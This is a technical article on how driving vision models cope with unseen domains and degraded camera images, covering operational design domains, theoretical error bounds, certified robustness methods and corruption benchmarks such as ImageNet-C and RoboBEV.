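# Domain generalisation and corruption robustness as safety requirements for driving vision models

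## What can change between the training images and the road

A driving vision model is a neural network that turns images from a car's cameras into information that driving software can act on, such as the positions of other road users or the path the car should take. Engineers train it on recorded or computer-rendered images from a limited set of cities, seasons and cameras. The finished car then meets fog, low sun, a muddy lens, or a country whose road signs were not in the training images. Research on domain generalisation studies how well models perform in conditions absent from their training data, and research on corruption robustness studies how well they perform on degraded images. Both fields mostly report benchmark scores, but generalisation and robustness also affect safety in a car that steers or brakes by camera, because the rest of its software gets all its information about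 the road from the vision model.

### From the camera to the brake

Many driving models are object detectors, which draw a box round each car, cyclist and pedestrian and give it a class name and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, dividing the image into regions such as road, pavement and kerb. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) lists detection and segmentation as perception tasks, along with tracking, which links the boxes from one frame to the next. Other networks trace lane markings as curves, or merge the views from several cameras into a bird's-eye map centred on the car. Some newer designs directly output a trajectory, the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds.

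Suppose a car is doing 60 km/h on an unlit road and a person in dark clothes steps out ahead. The detector proposes a box around the person with a confidence of 0.3, but the software discards everything below 0.5 because braking for false detections is also dangerous. The tracker then has nothing to follow, and the module that calculates time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) has no object to work with. The car may well have automatic emergency braking, which the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the US federal rule, defines as a system that detects an imminent collision and controls the brakes to avoid or soften it. The system doesn't brake, because the detection was discarded before reaching it. Since every component worked as built, engineers treat this as a problem of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) rather than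 a hardware or software fault.

A late detection can be nearly as bad as a missed one. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h brakes at 8 m/s² and needs half a second to process the images and build up brake pressure. It covers 8.3 metres in that half second and 17.4 more while braking, about 26 in total. If the detector finds a pedestrian at 40 metres, the car stops about 14 metres short. If darkness or fog cuts the first reliable detection to 20 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 34 km/h. This is why Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, want a specification for pedestrian detection to state a detection range for each scenario, with bounds on uncertainty and timing.

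### Changes in the scene, the light and the camera

Even in a sharp, well-lit image, the signs, vehicles, lane markings or pedestrians' clothing can look different from those in training. For *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, drove three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards a dummy in various outfits. The Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a person. The Subaru Forester stopped short of the dummy in every trial but one. The institute could not say why the Honda and the Mazda struggled, so gaps in training data are only one possible explanation.

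Weather and lighting can change while the scene stays the same. Fog lowers contrast more for distant objects, so it first hides the distant pedestrians, whom a fast car most needs to see. Rain adds streaks and reflections. Night removes most of the light, and what remains comes from headlamps and street lamps. Low sun can wash out the part of the image that shows the road ahead.

The camera can also change the image. Dirt or droplets cover part of the view, vibration blurs it, the sensor adds noise in the dark, and compression leaves blocky traces. A new mounting position can mislead a model even though it doesn't degrade the image. On a flat road, with the camera pointing level, the distance to a point on the ground equals the camera's height times its focal length, divided by how far below the horizon the point appears in the image. If the camera is raised from 1.5 metres to 2 metres, the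 image row that corresponded to 30 metres now corresponds to 40. A network that learned distances from the lower camera will therefore place every pedestrian too close. If the camera is lowered instead, the network will place them too far away.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a set of artificially degraded driving clips, sorts twelve degradations into three families: weather (including fog, rain and snow), optical (including blur and a partly covered lens) and sensor (including noise, wrong exposure and compression). All twelve are changes in the light or the camera. Because they are applied to finished clips, they don't cover changes of location, such as driving in another country.

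Several of these changes can happen at once. On a winter evening, falling snow can affect the atmosphere while snow on the road changes the scene by hiding the lane markings and snow on the lens blocks the camera.

### Domains, corruptions and perturbations

A domain is the set of conditions that images come from, such as a particular city, season, camera or rendering engine. Domain shift is a difference between the domain a model was trained in and the one it is used in. In *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025) identify shifts from synthetic to real images and from one real setting to another as major obstacles for automated vehicles.

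The two standard responses to these changes differ in what the developer knows in advance. In unsupervised domain adaptation, the developer has unlabelled images from the target domain and adjusts the model to them. For example, a company with labelled images from Germany could record a few weeks of video in Norway and adapt its model to that. In domain generalisation, the developer has no Norwegian video and may not even know that the car will go to Norway, so the model has to learn patterns from its source data alone that hold in many unseen places. Adaptation is usually easier, but someone has to foresee the target domain and collect data there, so it doesn't help a car that drives into fog nobody planned for.

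The two are harder to separate in practice than in theory. Schwonberg and Gottschalk complain that many methods for generalising from synthetic to real images use real photographs during training, for instance to borrow their visual style. They accept that this is pragmatic, but think it avoids the actual problem and makes scores hard to compare. It is similarly hard to be sure that a condition is "unseen" for vision foundation models, which are large image networks pretrained on huge web collections, because nobody can list what was in their training data.

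A corruption is a degradation of the image that leaves the scene as it was. A perturbation is a small change that should make no difference to the model's output. The usual formal versions come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the work behind the corruption benchmarks and their severity levels. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with true labels $y$ from a distribution $D$, and corruptions $c$ from a set $C$, they define corruption robustness as

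$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(c(x)) = y)\,\big]$$

In words: pick a corruption, measure how often the model is still right, and average over the corruptions. For perturbations $\varepsilon$ from a set $\mathcal{E}$ the formula becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim \mathcal{E}}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x))\,\big]$$

Perturbation robustness leaves out the true label and compares the model's predictions before and after the change, so a model that misses the same pedestrian both times still gets a perfect consistency score. In the first formula, $C$ is meant to approximate how often each corruption occurs in the world. For a car, that depends on where and when people drive it, so the same model would earn different scores in Phoenix and in Bergen.

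Both formulas describe the average case. Worst-case robustness requires the output to stay correct under every change within some bound, so even one harmful change in a million counts as a failure. Improving one kind of robustness can reduce the other. In experiments from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), training against worst-case changes made models more robust to small perturbations but significantly worse on fog and altered contrast. Fog and dirt don't select the most harmful pattern of pixels, so the average case is the natural measure for them, provided each condition is averaged separately.

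### What the scores measure

Segmentation models are usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels that both the model and the human annotator gave to that class, divided by the number that either of them gave to it. The mIoU is the average over the classes. For example, an image of 10,000 pixels might contain 7,000 of road, 2,800 of car and 200 of pedestrian. If the model mislabels half of the pedestrian pixels as road and gets the rest right, car scores 100%, road scores 7,000 out of 7,100, or 98.6%, and pedestrian scores 100 out of 200, or 50%. The mIoU is 82.9%, although the model labelled 99% of the pixels correctly.

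Because mIoU gives every class equal weight, it reflects errors on a small class that would barely change plain accuracy, but each class counts for less as the number of classes grows. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a widely used set of street scenes from mostly German cities, a model whose pedestrian score fell from 80% to zero would lose only about four points of mIoU. Benchmarks also usually pool the pixels of the whole test set, so one person close to the camera outweighs a dozen far away.

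Detectors get mean average precision, or mAP. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a real object of its class by enough, often an intersection over union of at least 0.5. Say the test images contain four pedestrians, and the model returns four boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Share of boxes correct so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 |
| 0.70 | no (a post) | 2/3 |
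| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 |

The detector drew no box for the fourth pedestrian, so that pedestrian counts as 0. In its simplest form, average precision is the sum of the last column's values at each correct box, divided by the number of real pedestrians. Here that is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%. If cars score 91%, the mAP over the two classes is 80%. This score covers all confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one. At a threshold of 0.8, this detector finds only two of the four pedestrians, which the mAP doesn't show.

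Averaging over conditions can also hide poor performance in the rarer ones. Suppose a test set holds 900 pedestrians by day, of whom the model finds 96%, and 100 by night, of whom it finds 30%. Overall it finds 89.4%. A new version that found 98% by day but only 20% by night would look like an improvement, because the overall figure would rise to 90.2%.

Something similar has happened on real roads. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (IIHS, 2022) reports that vehicles with pedestrian emergency braking had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than those without it. There was no difference on unlit roads at night, and most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. These figures cover whole systems, including headlamps and any radar, so they do not isolate the vision model. They are also becoming dated. *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* (ConsumerAffairs)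 reports that cars tested by AAA, the American motoring association, avoided the pedestrian at night in 60% of track runs in 2025, compared with none in 2019. Performance is still uneven, though. In the same research, according to Carrier Management (2025), cars avoided 95% of collisions by day when the dummy wore high-visibility clothing, but at night the clothing helped some systems and made others stop detecting the pedestrian altogether.

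### The operational design domain

A manufacturer can limit the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work by declaring an operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) quotes the definition of an ODD from SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary. That definition includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New ISO standard for the safety of self-driving vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503 divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, meaning everything that moves. New countries and bad weather fit easily into these categories, but a dirty lens has no obvious place in them.

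An ODD also describes conditions in words, but a vision model works on pixels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* distinguishes the ODD, a relatively high-level description, from the domain of concrete sensor inputs. For example, "light rain" covers both a grey noon and a dusk when puddles reflect headlamps, and a training set can include many images of light rain but none taken at such a dusk.

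If a manufacturer leaves a hard condition out of the ODD, the vehicle must still be able to recognise that condition. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the terms for approving fully automated vehicles, requires the system to detect and respond to whatever matters for driving within its ODD. The system must also recognise the ODD's boundaries, anticipate leaving it, and bring the vehicle to a safe stop when it reaches a boundary. The conditions it has to recognise include rain, snow, fog, light level and the state of the lane markings. A car whose ODD excludes fog therefore does not need to be able to drive in fog, but it must still detect fog, perhaps with the same cameras whose view the fog obscures.

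Inside the ODD, where a lens can get dirty on a clear day, a system must also either keep performing or detect in time that it cannot. Research on generalisation and corruption robustness aims to keep it performing, while degradation detection software detects when the cameras have become unreliable. The car may then only need to slow down, not stop. The car that detected its pedestrian at 20 metres hit them because it was driving at a speed suited to a detection range of 40 metres. If it had detected its reduced range and slowed to 50 km/h, it would have stopped in 19 metres.

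Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has both extended its system to harsher weather and paused service because of weather, though its cars carry radar and lidar as well as cameras. The company's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) said that the system handled rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that Waymo was extending it to snowier weather. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company paused service in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Days later, Waymo announced a pause before another forecast storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The first incident was caused by water on the road rather than blinded cameras, but the pause still came too late for the cars already stuck. Pausing before the next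 storm required only a weather forecast and a person to act on it.

Neither forecasts nor a list of conditions covers everything. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) argues that traffic is an open world in which almost anything can happen at any time. Choosing a smaller operational design domain (ODD) reduces the risk but cannot remove it, because the engineers may be wrong about where its boundaries lie.

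## What theory can guarantee about unseen conditions

Tests only cover conditions that somebody has photographed or simulated. A mathematical guarantee could put an upper limit on a model's error in a new city or a new kind of weather before anyone has labelled images from it. That would be valuable in a safety case, the structured argument that a car is acceptably safe. Theorists have proved bounds on the average error across a new domain, and they have also certified that a model's output for a particular image can't change under any alteration within a stated range.

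### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known bound on error in a new domain comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers that choose between two answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". For a model $h$ from a family $\mathcal{H}$ (say, every possible setting of one network's weights), it reads

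$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda$$

The left side is the target error, the share of images the model gets wrong in the new domain. The first term on the right is the source error, the same share in the domain the training data came from. A developer can measure the source error on images held back from training.

The middle term is half the divergence between the domains. Any two models in the family disagree with each other on some fraction of daytime images and some fraction of night images, and the term is the largest gap between those two fractions for any pair. If one pair disagrees on 5% of day images and 45% of night images, and no pair has a wider gap, the term is 0.40. Measuring disagreement requires no labels because it only compares the models' predictions with each other.

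The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single model in the family could achieve. It is large when the same input has different correct answers in the two domains. For example, a yellow line separates opposing traffic in the United States, but in Germany it is a temporary marking that overrides the white lines at roadworks. A model given only the line as input can't be right in both countries, however much data it trains on.

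To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint model. Wherever $h$ is wrong in the target domain, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus their disagreement rate there. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate in the source domain by at most half the divergence. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The source and target errors of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

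Suppose the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.40 and $\lambda$ is 0.02. The bound then guarantees a target error of at most 0.47, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The model's actual error on the new images may be only 0.06, but we can't infer that from the bound.

Even 0.40 is optimistic for a change of weather. One way to estimate the divergence is to train a classifier to tell source images from target images. If it misclassifies a share $e$ of them, half the divergence is at least $1 - 2e$, provided the classifier comes from a suitable family. A value of 0.40 corresponds to a classifier that can tell the domains apart only 70% of the time, and clear noon and foggy night are much easier to distinguish than that. At 99% accuracy the term is at least 0.98 and the whole bound exceeds 1, so it places no limit on the error rate. This method also gives only a lower limit on the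 divergence, while a guarantee needs an upper one. Computing the divergence exactly would require finding the best classifier in the family, which is computationally hard even for linear models.

Ben-David and colleagues didn't try to calculate a meaningful bound in their experiments, which classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. With a finite sample, the bound also includes a term for sampling error. For their linear classifier and 5,000 unlabelled reviews per domain, that term alone is nearly 10 at 95% confidence, though no error rate can exceed 1. The experiments did show that more distant source domains led to higher error on the target. A carmaker could use the same kind of distance estimate to decide which country to collect labels in first.

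A more basic problem is that the developer can't compute the bound for a car in unforeseen weather, because the source error is the only known term. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled target images, and a developer who had enough of those could train on them. Estimating the divergence requires unlabelled target images, which the developer also lacks in domain generalisation.

### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

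A better training method can't remove the need for those terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010) by constructing pairs of target domains that no method can tell apart. Their construction is abstract but translates easily to driving.

Suppose a developer trains a model on labelled images from a city and unlabelled images from a foggy port, where dark upright shapes stand along the quay. The shapes could all be people or all be bollards, and the camera images would be exactly the same. If the model answers "person" for 70% of the shapes, it is wrong about 30% of them in the first case and 70% in the second. Whatever the model answers, its two error rates add up to 100%, so in one case it is wrong at least half the time. Collecting more unlabelled images doesn't help, because they would be the same in both cases.

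Real ports are not designed to confuse cameras, and adaptation often works in practice, as the same paper acknowledges, but the theorem is about what can be guaranteed. To guarantee anything about the port, the developer has to make an assumption that rules out one of the two possibilities, for example that whatever looks like a person in the city is also a person in the port.

Low error in the source domain does not guarantee low error in the target, even if the images in the two domains are similar and any given image would get the same label in both. The paper's counterexample places data points along a line at small, equal steps. The source domain has the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the target has the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. Each model in the family picks a cut-off and answers 1 below it and 0 above. Small enough steps make the domains arbitrarily similar, and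 no point has two labels because the domains share no points. The model that is perfect on the source is still wrong on every target point. Adding the assumption that some model in the family does well in both domains, which means that $\lambda$ must be small, restores the guarantee. Photographs of roads resemble this example in one respect. Two of them are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so assuming that identical images have the same label guarantees very little.

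Later theory has changed the assumption but not removed it. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) finds that a guarantee still requires some structure linking what the learner observed to where it is tested. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) has discouraging results for unrestricted domains, but shows that learning is possible from enough training domains if the data in each follow a particular statistical form. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) assumes that the training domains together cover every value of the factors that determine the label. Under this assumption, a pedestrian detector's training data could include wheelchair users only in the summer images, for example, but could not omit them entirely.

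In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) make an assumption closer to how a test programme works. They suppose that there is one model that performs reasonably well in every domain, and that the training domains are random draws from the same collection as the future ones. They then work out how many domains a learner must see to keep its error below a threshold in all but a small share of new domains. In the worst case, this number grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of models is. They count failed domains because an average error could hide complete failure in some of them.

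Random draws would also let a developer check a finished model. If the model passed in all of 299 randomly chosen domains, the developer could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than 1% of the domains in the collection. But carmakers record video where they have vehicles and permits rather than at random, and several weeks of video from one city hardly count as separate draws.

### Assuming that domains differ by a known transformation

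Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, make a more specific assumption. They suppose that the images in every domain come from one common stock of underlying images through a transformation $G(x, e)$, where $x$ is the underlying image and $e$ is the setting for that domain. If $G$ darkens the image, then $e$ could run from noon to dusk. They also assume that the transformation doesn't affect the label:

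$$P(Y = y \mid X = x) = P(Y^e = y \mid X^e = G(x, e))$$

A pedestrian at noon is still a pedestrian at dusk. The aim is to find the model $f$ with the lowest expected loss $\ell$, a penalty for wrong predictions, in the worst of all domains, including those that supplied no data:

$$\min_f \; \max_e \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(f(G(X, e)),\, Y)\,\big]$$

The next step is to restrict the search to models whose output stays the same under the transformation, so that $f(x) = f(G(x, e))$ for every $e$. Such a model has the same loss in every domain, so the maximum over domains is no longer needed. The problem becomes minimising the error on the underlying images while keeping the output constant across $e$. If the model is wrong on 5% of the underlying images, it is wrong on 5% at every level of darkness, including levels that nobody photographed. This guarantee holds for unseen domains as long as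 the assumptions about $G$ hold.

No deep network meets the condition exactly, so the training algorithm allows a small average change in the output. At each step it makes a transformed copy of every image, measures how much the prediction changes, and adds that change, multiplied by a weight, to the loss. The weight rises while the average change is above the permitted margin and falls when it is below.

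$G$ is hard to obtain because the difference between a dry street and a wet one, unlike a rotation, has no exact formula. Robey and colleagues therefore approximate $G$ with a second network, trained on the available domains to translate images from one into another. On benchmarks that included microscope images from different hospitals, their method was up to 30 percentage points more accurate than earlier ones. They accept that a learned transformation can't be expected to capture everything that varies in unseen domains. If the translation network was trained only on dry and rainy streets, the resulting driving model has no guarantee for snow.

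Thick enough fog also breaks the assumption about labels, because an empty road and a road with a pedestrian on it produce the same grey image. A model whose output never changes with fog would have to give the same answer for both roads in clear weather too, which makes it useless. The developer therefore has to limit $e$ to densities at which the pedestrian is still visible to the camera, much as an ODD can exclude the densest fog.

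### Certificates measured in pixels

Certified robustness is a narrower guarantee, a proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's prediction for a given image. Exact methods check every possible change, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, reported that none had scaled beyond moderate networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes). Their method works with networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box.

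Randomised smoothing takes an ordinary classifier and runs it on many copies of the image, each with different random noise added to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. The answer then can't change for any alteration smaller than

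$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The size of an alteration is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The formula works because a small alteration only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so the network's answer can change on only a limited share of them. The formula is also tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

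With $\sigma = 0.25$, pixel values from 0 to 1, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is about 0.32. A one-megapixel colour image has three million values. If they all change equally, the guarantee covers a change of at most 0.32 divided by the square root of three million, or about 0.000185, in each. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is a twentieth of one brightness step, too little for an ordinary image file to record. A light haze, made by mixing 10% white into a mid-grey image, changes the image by about 270 times the certified radius.

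Cohen and colleagues designed the certificate for a different problem, in which an attacker picks changes that mislead the model but are too small for a person to notice. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly, with a proof that the classification holds for every change within the radius. The last column shows each radius as an equal change to every value of a 224 × 224 image.

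| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without alteration | Equal change, in brightness steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.7 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 1.3 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 2.0 |

Larger images tolerate more noise before their content disappears, so $\sigma$ can rise with resolution. But if $\sigma$ grows in proportion to the width of the image, the radius and the square root of the number of pixels grow at the same rate, so the permitted change per pixel stays the same.

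Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it by sampling, and the proof holds only with a chosen level of confidence. With 100 noisy copies per frame, a camera running at 30 frames a second would need 3,000 network runs every second.

### Certificates measured in haze or brightness

Pixel distance is a poor measure of weather, since a slight haze changes every pixel. Some methods instead certify a range of a physical setting, such as brightness. *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing, 2020) randomises the transformation rather than the individual pixels. For brightness, the program adds one random offset to the whole image, runs the classifier, and repeats. The same formula applies, but $R$ is now a range of offsets. With the numbers used above, the answer is guaranteed not to change if the whole image brightens or darkens by up to 0.32, or 82 brightness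 steps, compared with a twentieth of a step for pixel noise.

On ImageNet, *TSS* reaches a certified accuracy of 61.4% for combined changes of contrast and brightness, and 30.4% for rotation. However, it models brightness as a pure shift with no upper limit on pixel values, so the certificate doesn't cover the detail lost when a camera faces low sun and the brightest areas saturate to white.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, deal with haze, contrast and blur. Each has a strength $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1. Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the contrast change makes bright areas brighter and dark areas darker. Haze mixes a fixed colour $C$ into every pixel $x$:

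$$x' = (1-\epsilon)\,x + \epsilon\, C$$

The tool can test the model by applying a strength of 0.5, checking the answer, and repeatedly halving the interval until it closes in on a strength at which the model fails. For haze, it can also produce a proof. With the image fixed, the haze formula is linear in $\epsilon$, and many small networks are piecewise linear. A solver called Marabou can therefore search for any haze level between 0 and a chosen limit at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. If it shows that none exists, the network is robust over the whole range for that image.

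Testing can miss a failure that a solver finds. For one photograph of a truck, testing put the first failure at a haze level of 0.365, where the network classified the truck as a bird. The solver found a failure at 0.0723, where the network classified it as a car. The classification was correct again by 0.18, so the halving search used in testing, which tried 0.5 and then 0.25, never reached the range containing the earlier failure. Such disagreements were rare, and on 30 traffic-sign images, proof and testing gave the same limits.

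The sign experiments also confirm that pixel distance can mislead. For one speed-limit sign, the second of two networks was certified against changes of up to 0.006 per pixel and the first against only 0.002, yet the first withstood more haze, up to 0.623 against 0.525. One class of sign seemed almost immune to haze because the two most accurate networks both gave that label to a blank image. A proof that an image of such a sign keeps its correct label in total haze would be valid, but it would not show whether the network can recognise the sign.

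Paterson and colleagues obtained their proofs on small, simple networks and images of 32 × 32 pixels. A one-megapixel camera image has about a thousand times as many pixels. The two sign networks they verified were right on only 82% and 85% of clear images, while the two most accurate networks, which they tested but did not verify, reached 98% or more. A chapter of Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) extends certification to real-world shifts that are harder to write as a formula, but its experiments also use small images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

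Apart from the obstacle of scale, each haze certificate applies to only one image, so 30 proofs guarantee nothing about a thirty-first. The certificate also covers only the haze in its formula, which has the same strength everywhere. Real fog affects distant objects more, so a single photograph of a foggy street contains many haze levels. If the fog removes 30% of the contrast over 20 metres, it removes 51% over 40. A proof for uniform haze up to 0.6 doesn't cover that photograph, even if no part of it is hazier than 0.6. An engineer could give the solver a separate haze level for each pixel, calculated from its distance, but headlamps lighting up the fog would need another formula. To apply the certificate to a road, someone would still have to photograph real fog and show that the images fall inside the set the solver checked.

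## Tests on artificially degraded images

Photographing real fog takes time, and people then have to label every image. Software can instead add fog, noise or blur to photographs that already have labels, which stay correct because the scene hasn't changed. A developer can also compare a model's results on the clear and degraded versions of the same photograph, so a drop in the score can't be due to a busier street. These tests are easy to repeat for every new version of a model, but their value depends on how well the software imitates real weather and camera faults.

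### ImageNet-C and its error score

Most corruption tests follow the design of ImageNet-C, a set of degraded photographs introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital changes such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every photograph in ImageNet's validation set has 75 degraded versions. The levels range from negligible changes to ones that make the subject hard to recognise.

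Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the scoring compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

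Suppose AlexNet gets 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90% of foggy images wrong at five severity levels, from the thinnest fog to the thickest, and a newer model gets 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80% wrong. The sums are 350 and 230, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 230/350, or 66%. This figure measures its errors relative to AlexNet's, not the share of foggy images it gets wrong, which rises from 20% in the thinnest fog to 80% in the thickest.

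A network can also have a low mCE because it is more accurate on clean images. ResNet-50, a standard network for many years, gets 23.9% of clean images wrong, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet, and has an mCE of 76.7%. To separate robustness from clean accuracy, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract each network's clean error before dividing. On this relative measure ResNet-50 scores 105%, so its accuracy falls slightly more than AlexNet's when the images are degraded. Some larger networks scored better, including ResNeXt-101 at 80.1%.

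The mCE gives every corruption the same weight, so frosted glass counts as much as fog, though a car will encounter fog far more often. Engineers can use the score to rank models, but not to estimate how often a model will fail on the road.

ImageNet-P, the companion set, tests whether a model's answer stays stable from one frame to the next. It turns each photograph into sequences of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly, for example because the picture gradually rotates or changes in size. The flip probability is the share of steps between frames at which the model changes its answer. A sequence of $n$ frames has $n-1$ steps, so if the model changes its answer $k$ times over $m$ sequences,

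$$FP = \frac{k}{m\,(n-1)}$$

ResNet-18 has a flip probability of 15.6% when the picture changes in size, as the image of a pedestrian does when a car approaches. At that rate, its answer would change four or five times in one second of video at 30 frames per second. A driving detector would probably change its answer less often, because it chooses among far fewer classes than ImageNet's 1,000, but a tracker can still lose a pedestrian whose label keeps changing. Stability and corruption robustness don't always improve together. Adding batch normalisation, a common training technique, to VGG-19 cut its mCE from 88.9% to 81.6% but made it less stable between frames.

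### Street scenes

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to street scenes from Cityscapes, and called the result Cityscapes-C. They dropped the comparison with AlexNet. Their main score, mean performance under corruption, is the detector's average precision $P_{c,s}$ averaged over all corruptions and severities:

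$$mPC = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}$$

Dividing a detector's score on degraded images by its score on clean images gives the share of performance it keeps. On Cityscapes, the score of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, fell from 36.4 to 12.2, so it kept only a third. These scores look low partly because they average over stricter overlap requirements than the usual 0.5. The same design kept 60% on PASCAL VOC, a collection of simpler everyday photographs. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects, which in a street scene are often the distant ones.

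The share of its clean-image performance that a detector keeps on corrupted images can mislead if reported alone. One version of the detector, trained only on images repainted in the style of artworks, kept 51.5%, while a version trained on both ordinary and repainted images kept 47.4%. But the second version scored higher on both clean images (36.3 against 28.5) and corrupted ones (17.2 against 14.7). The first kept a larger share only because its clean score was lower.

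How much a corruption changed the pixels was also a poor predictor of how much it hurt detection. Fog and brightness changes alter nearly every pixel but leave edges and shapes in place, whereas impulse noise alters only a few pixels but greatly reduced performance. Across the corruptions, detectors tended to keep slightly more of their performance where the pixels changed more. Developers therefore have to run the detector on corrupted images to find out which corruptions matter.

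Detectors have improved a great deal since 2019, but *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) finds that scores have risen faster on ordinary images than on corrupted ones. The benchmark covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. In segmentation, transformer models, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, generalised significantly better than convolutional ones, which build up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. The benchmark's main score is each model's worst result across the corruptions at a given severity. This suits a safety argument better than a mean, in which good results on brightness can offset failure in snow.

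### Several cameras, and cameras that fail

A car's software must locate objects in three dimensions, often by combining several cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, argued that many of the earlier corruptions were unrealistic for driving. They designed 27 corruptions for cameras and lidar, each with five severities, and applied them to three driving datasets. The corruptions include weather, sensor noise, fast-moving objects, distorted object shapes, and misalignment between the camera and lidar.

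Across 24 tests of 3D detectors, corruptions caused by motion reduced performance the most. Camera-only models were extremely vulnerable to degraded images, while models that combined cameras and lidar were more robust. Two of the resulting test sets, KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, are still used to test new detectors, for example in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026).

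*RoboBEV* (2023) introduced a similar test for models that merge the views from six cameras into a bird's-eye map. It adds two faults that a single photograph can't represent: "camera crash", where images go missing from a fixed set of cameras, and "frame lost", where each camera can drop out at random at every moment. The extended version, *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024), covers 33 models and eight corruptions at three severities. As severity rises, camera crash disables two, four and then five of the six cameras, while the chance of losing each frame in frame lost rises from two in six to four in six and then five in six.

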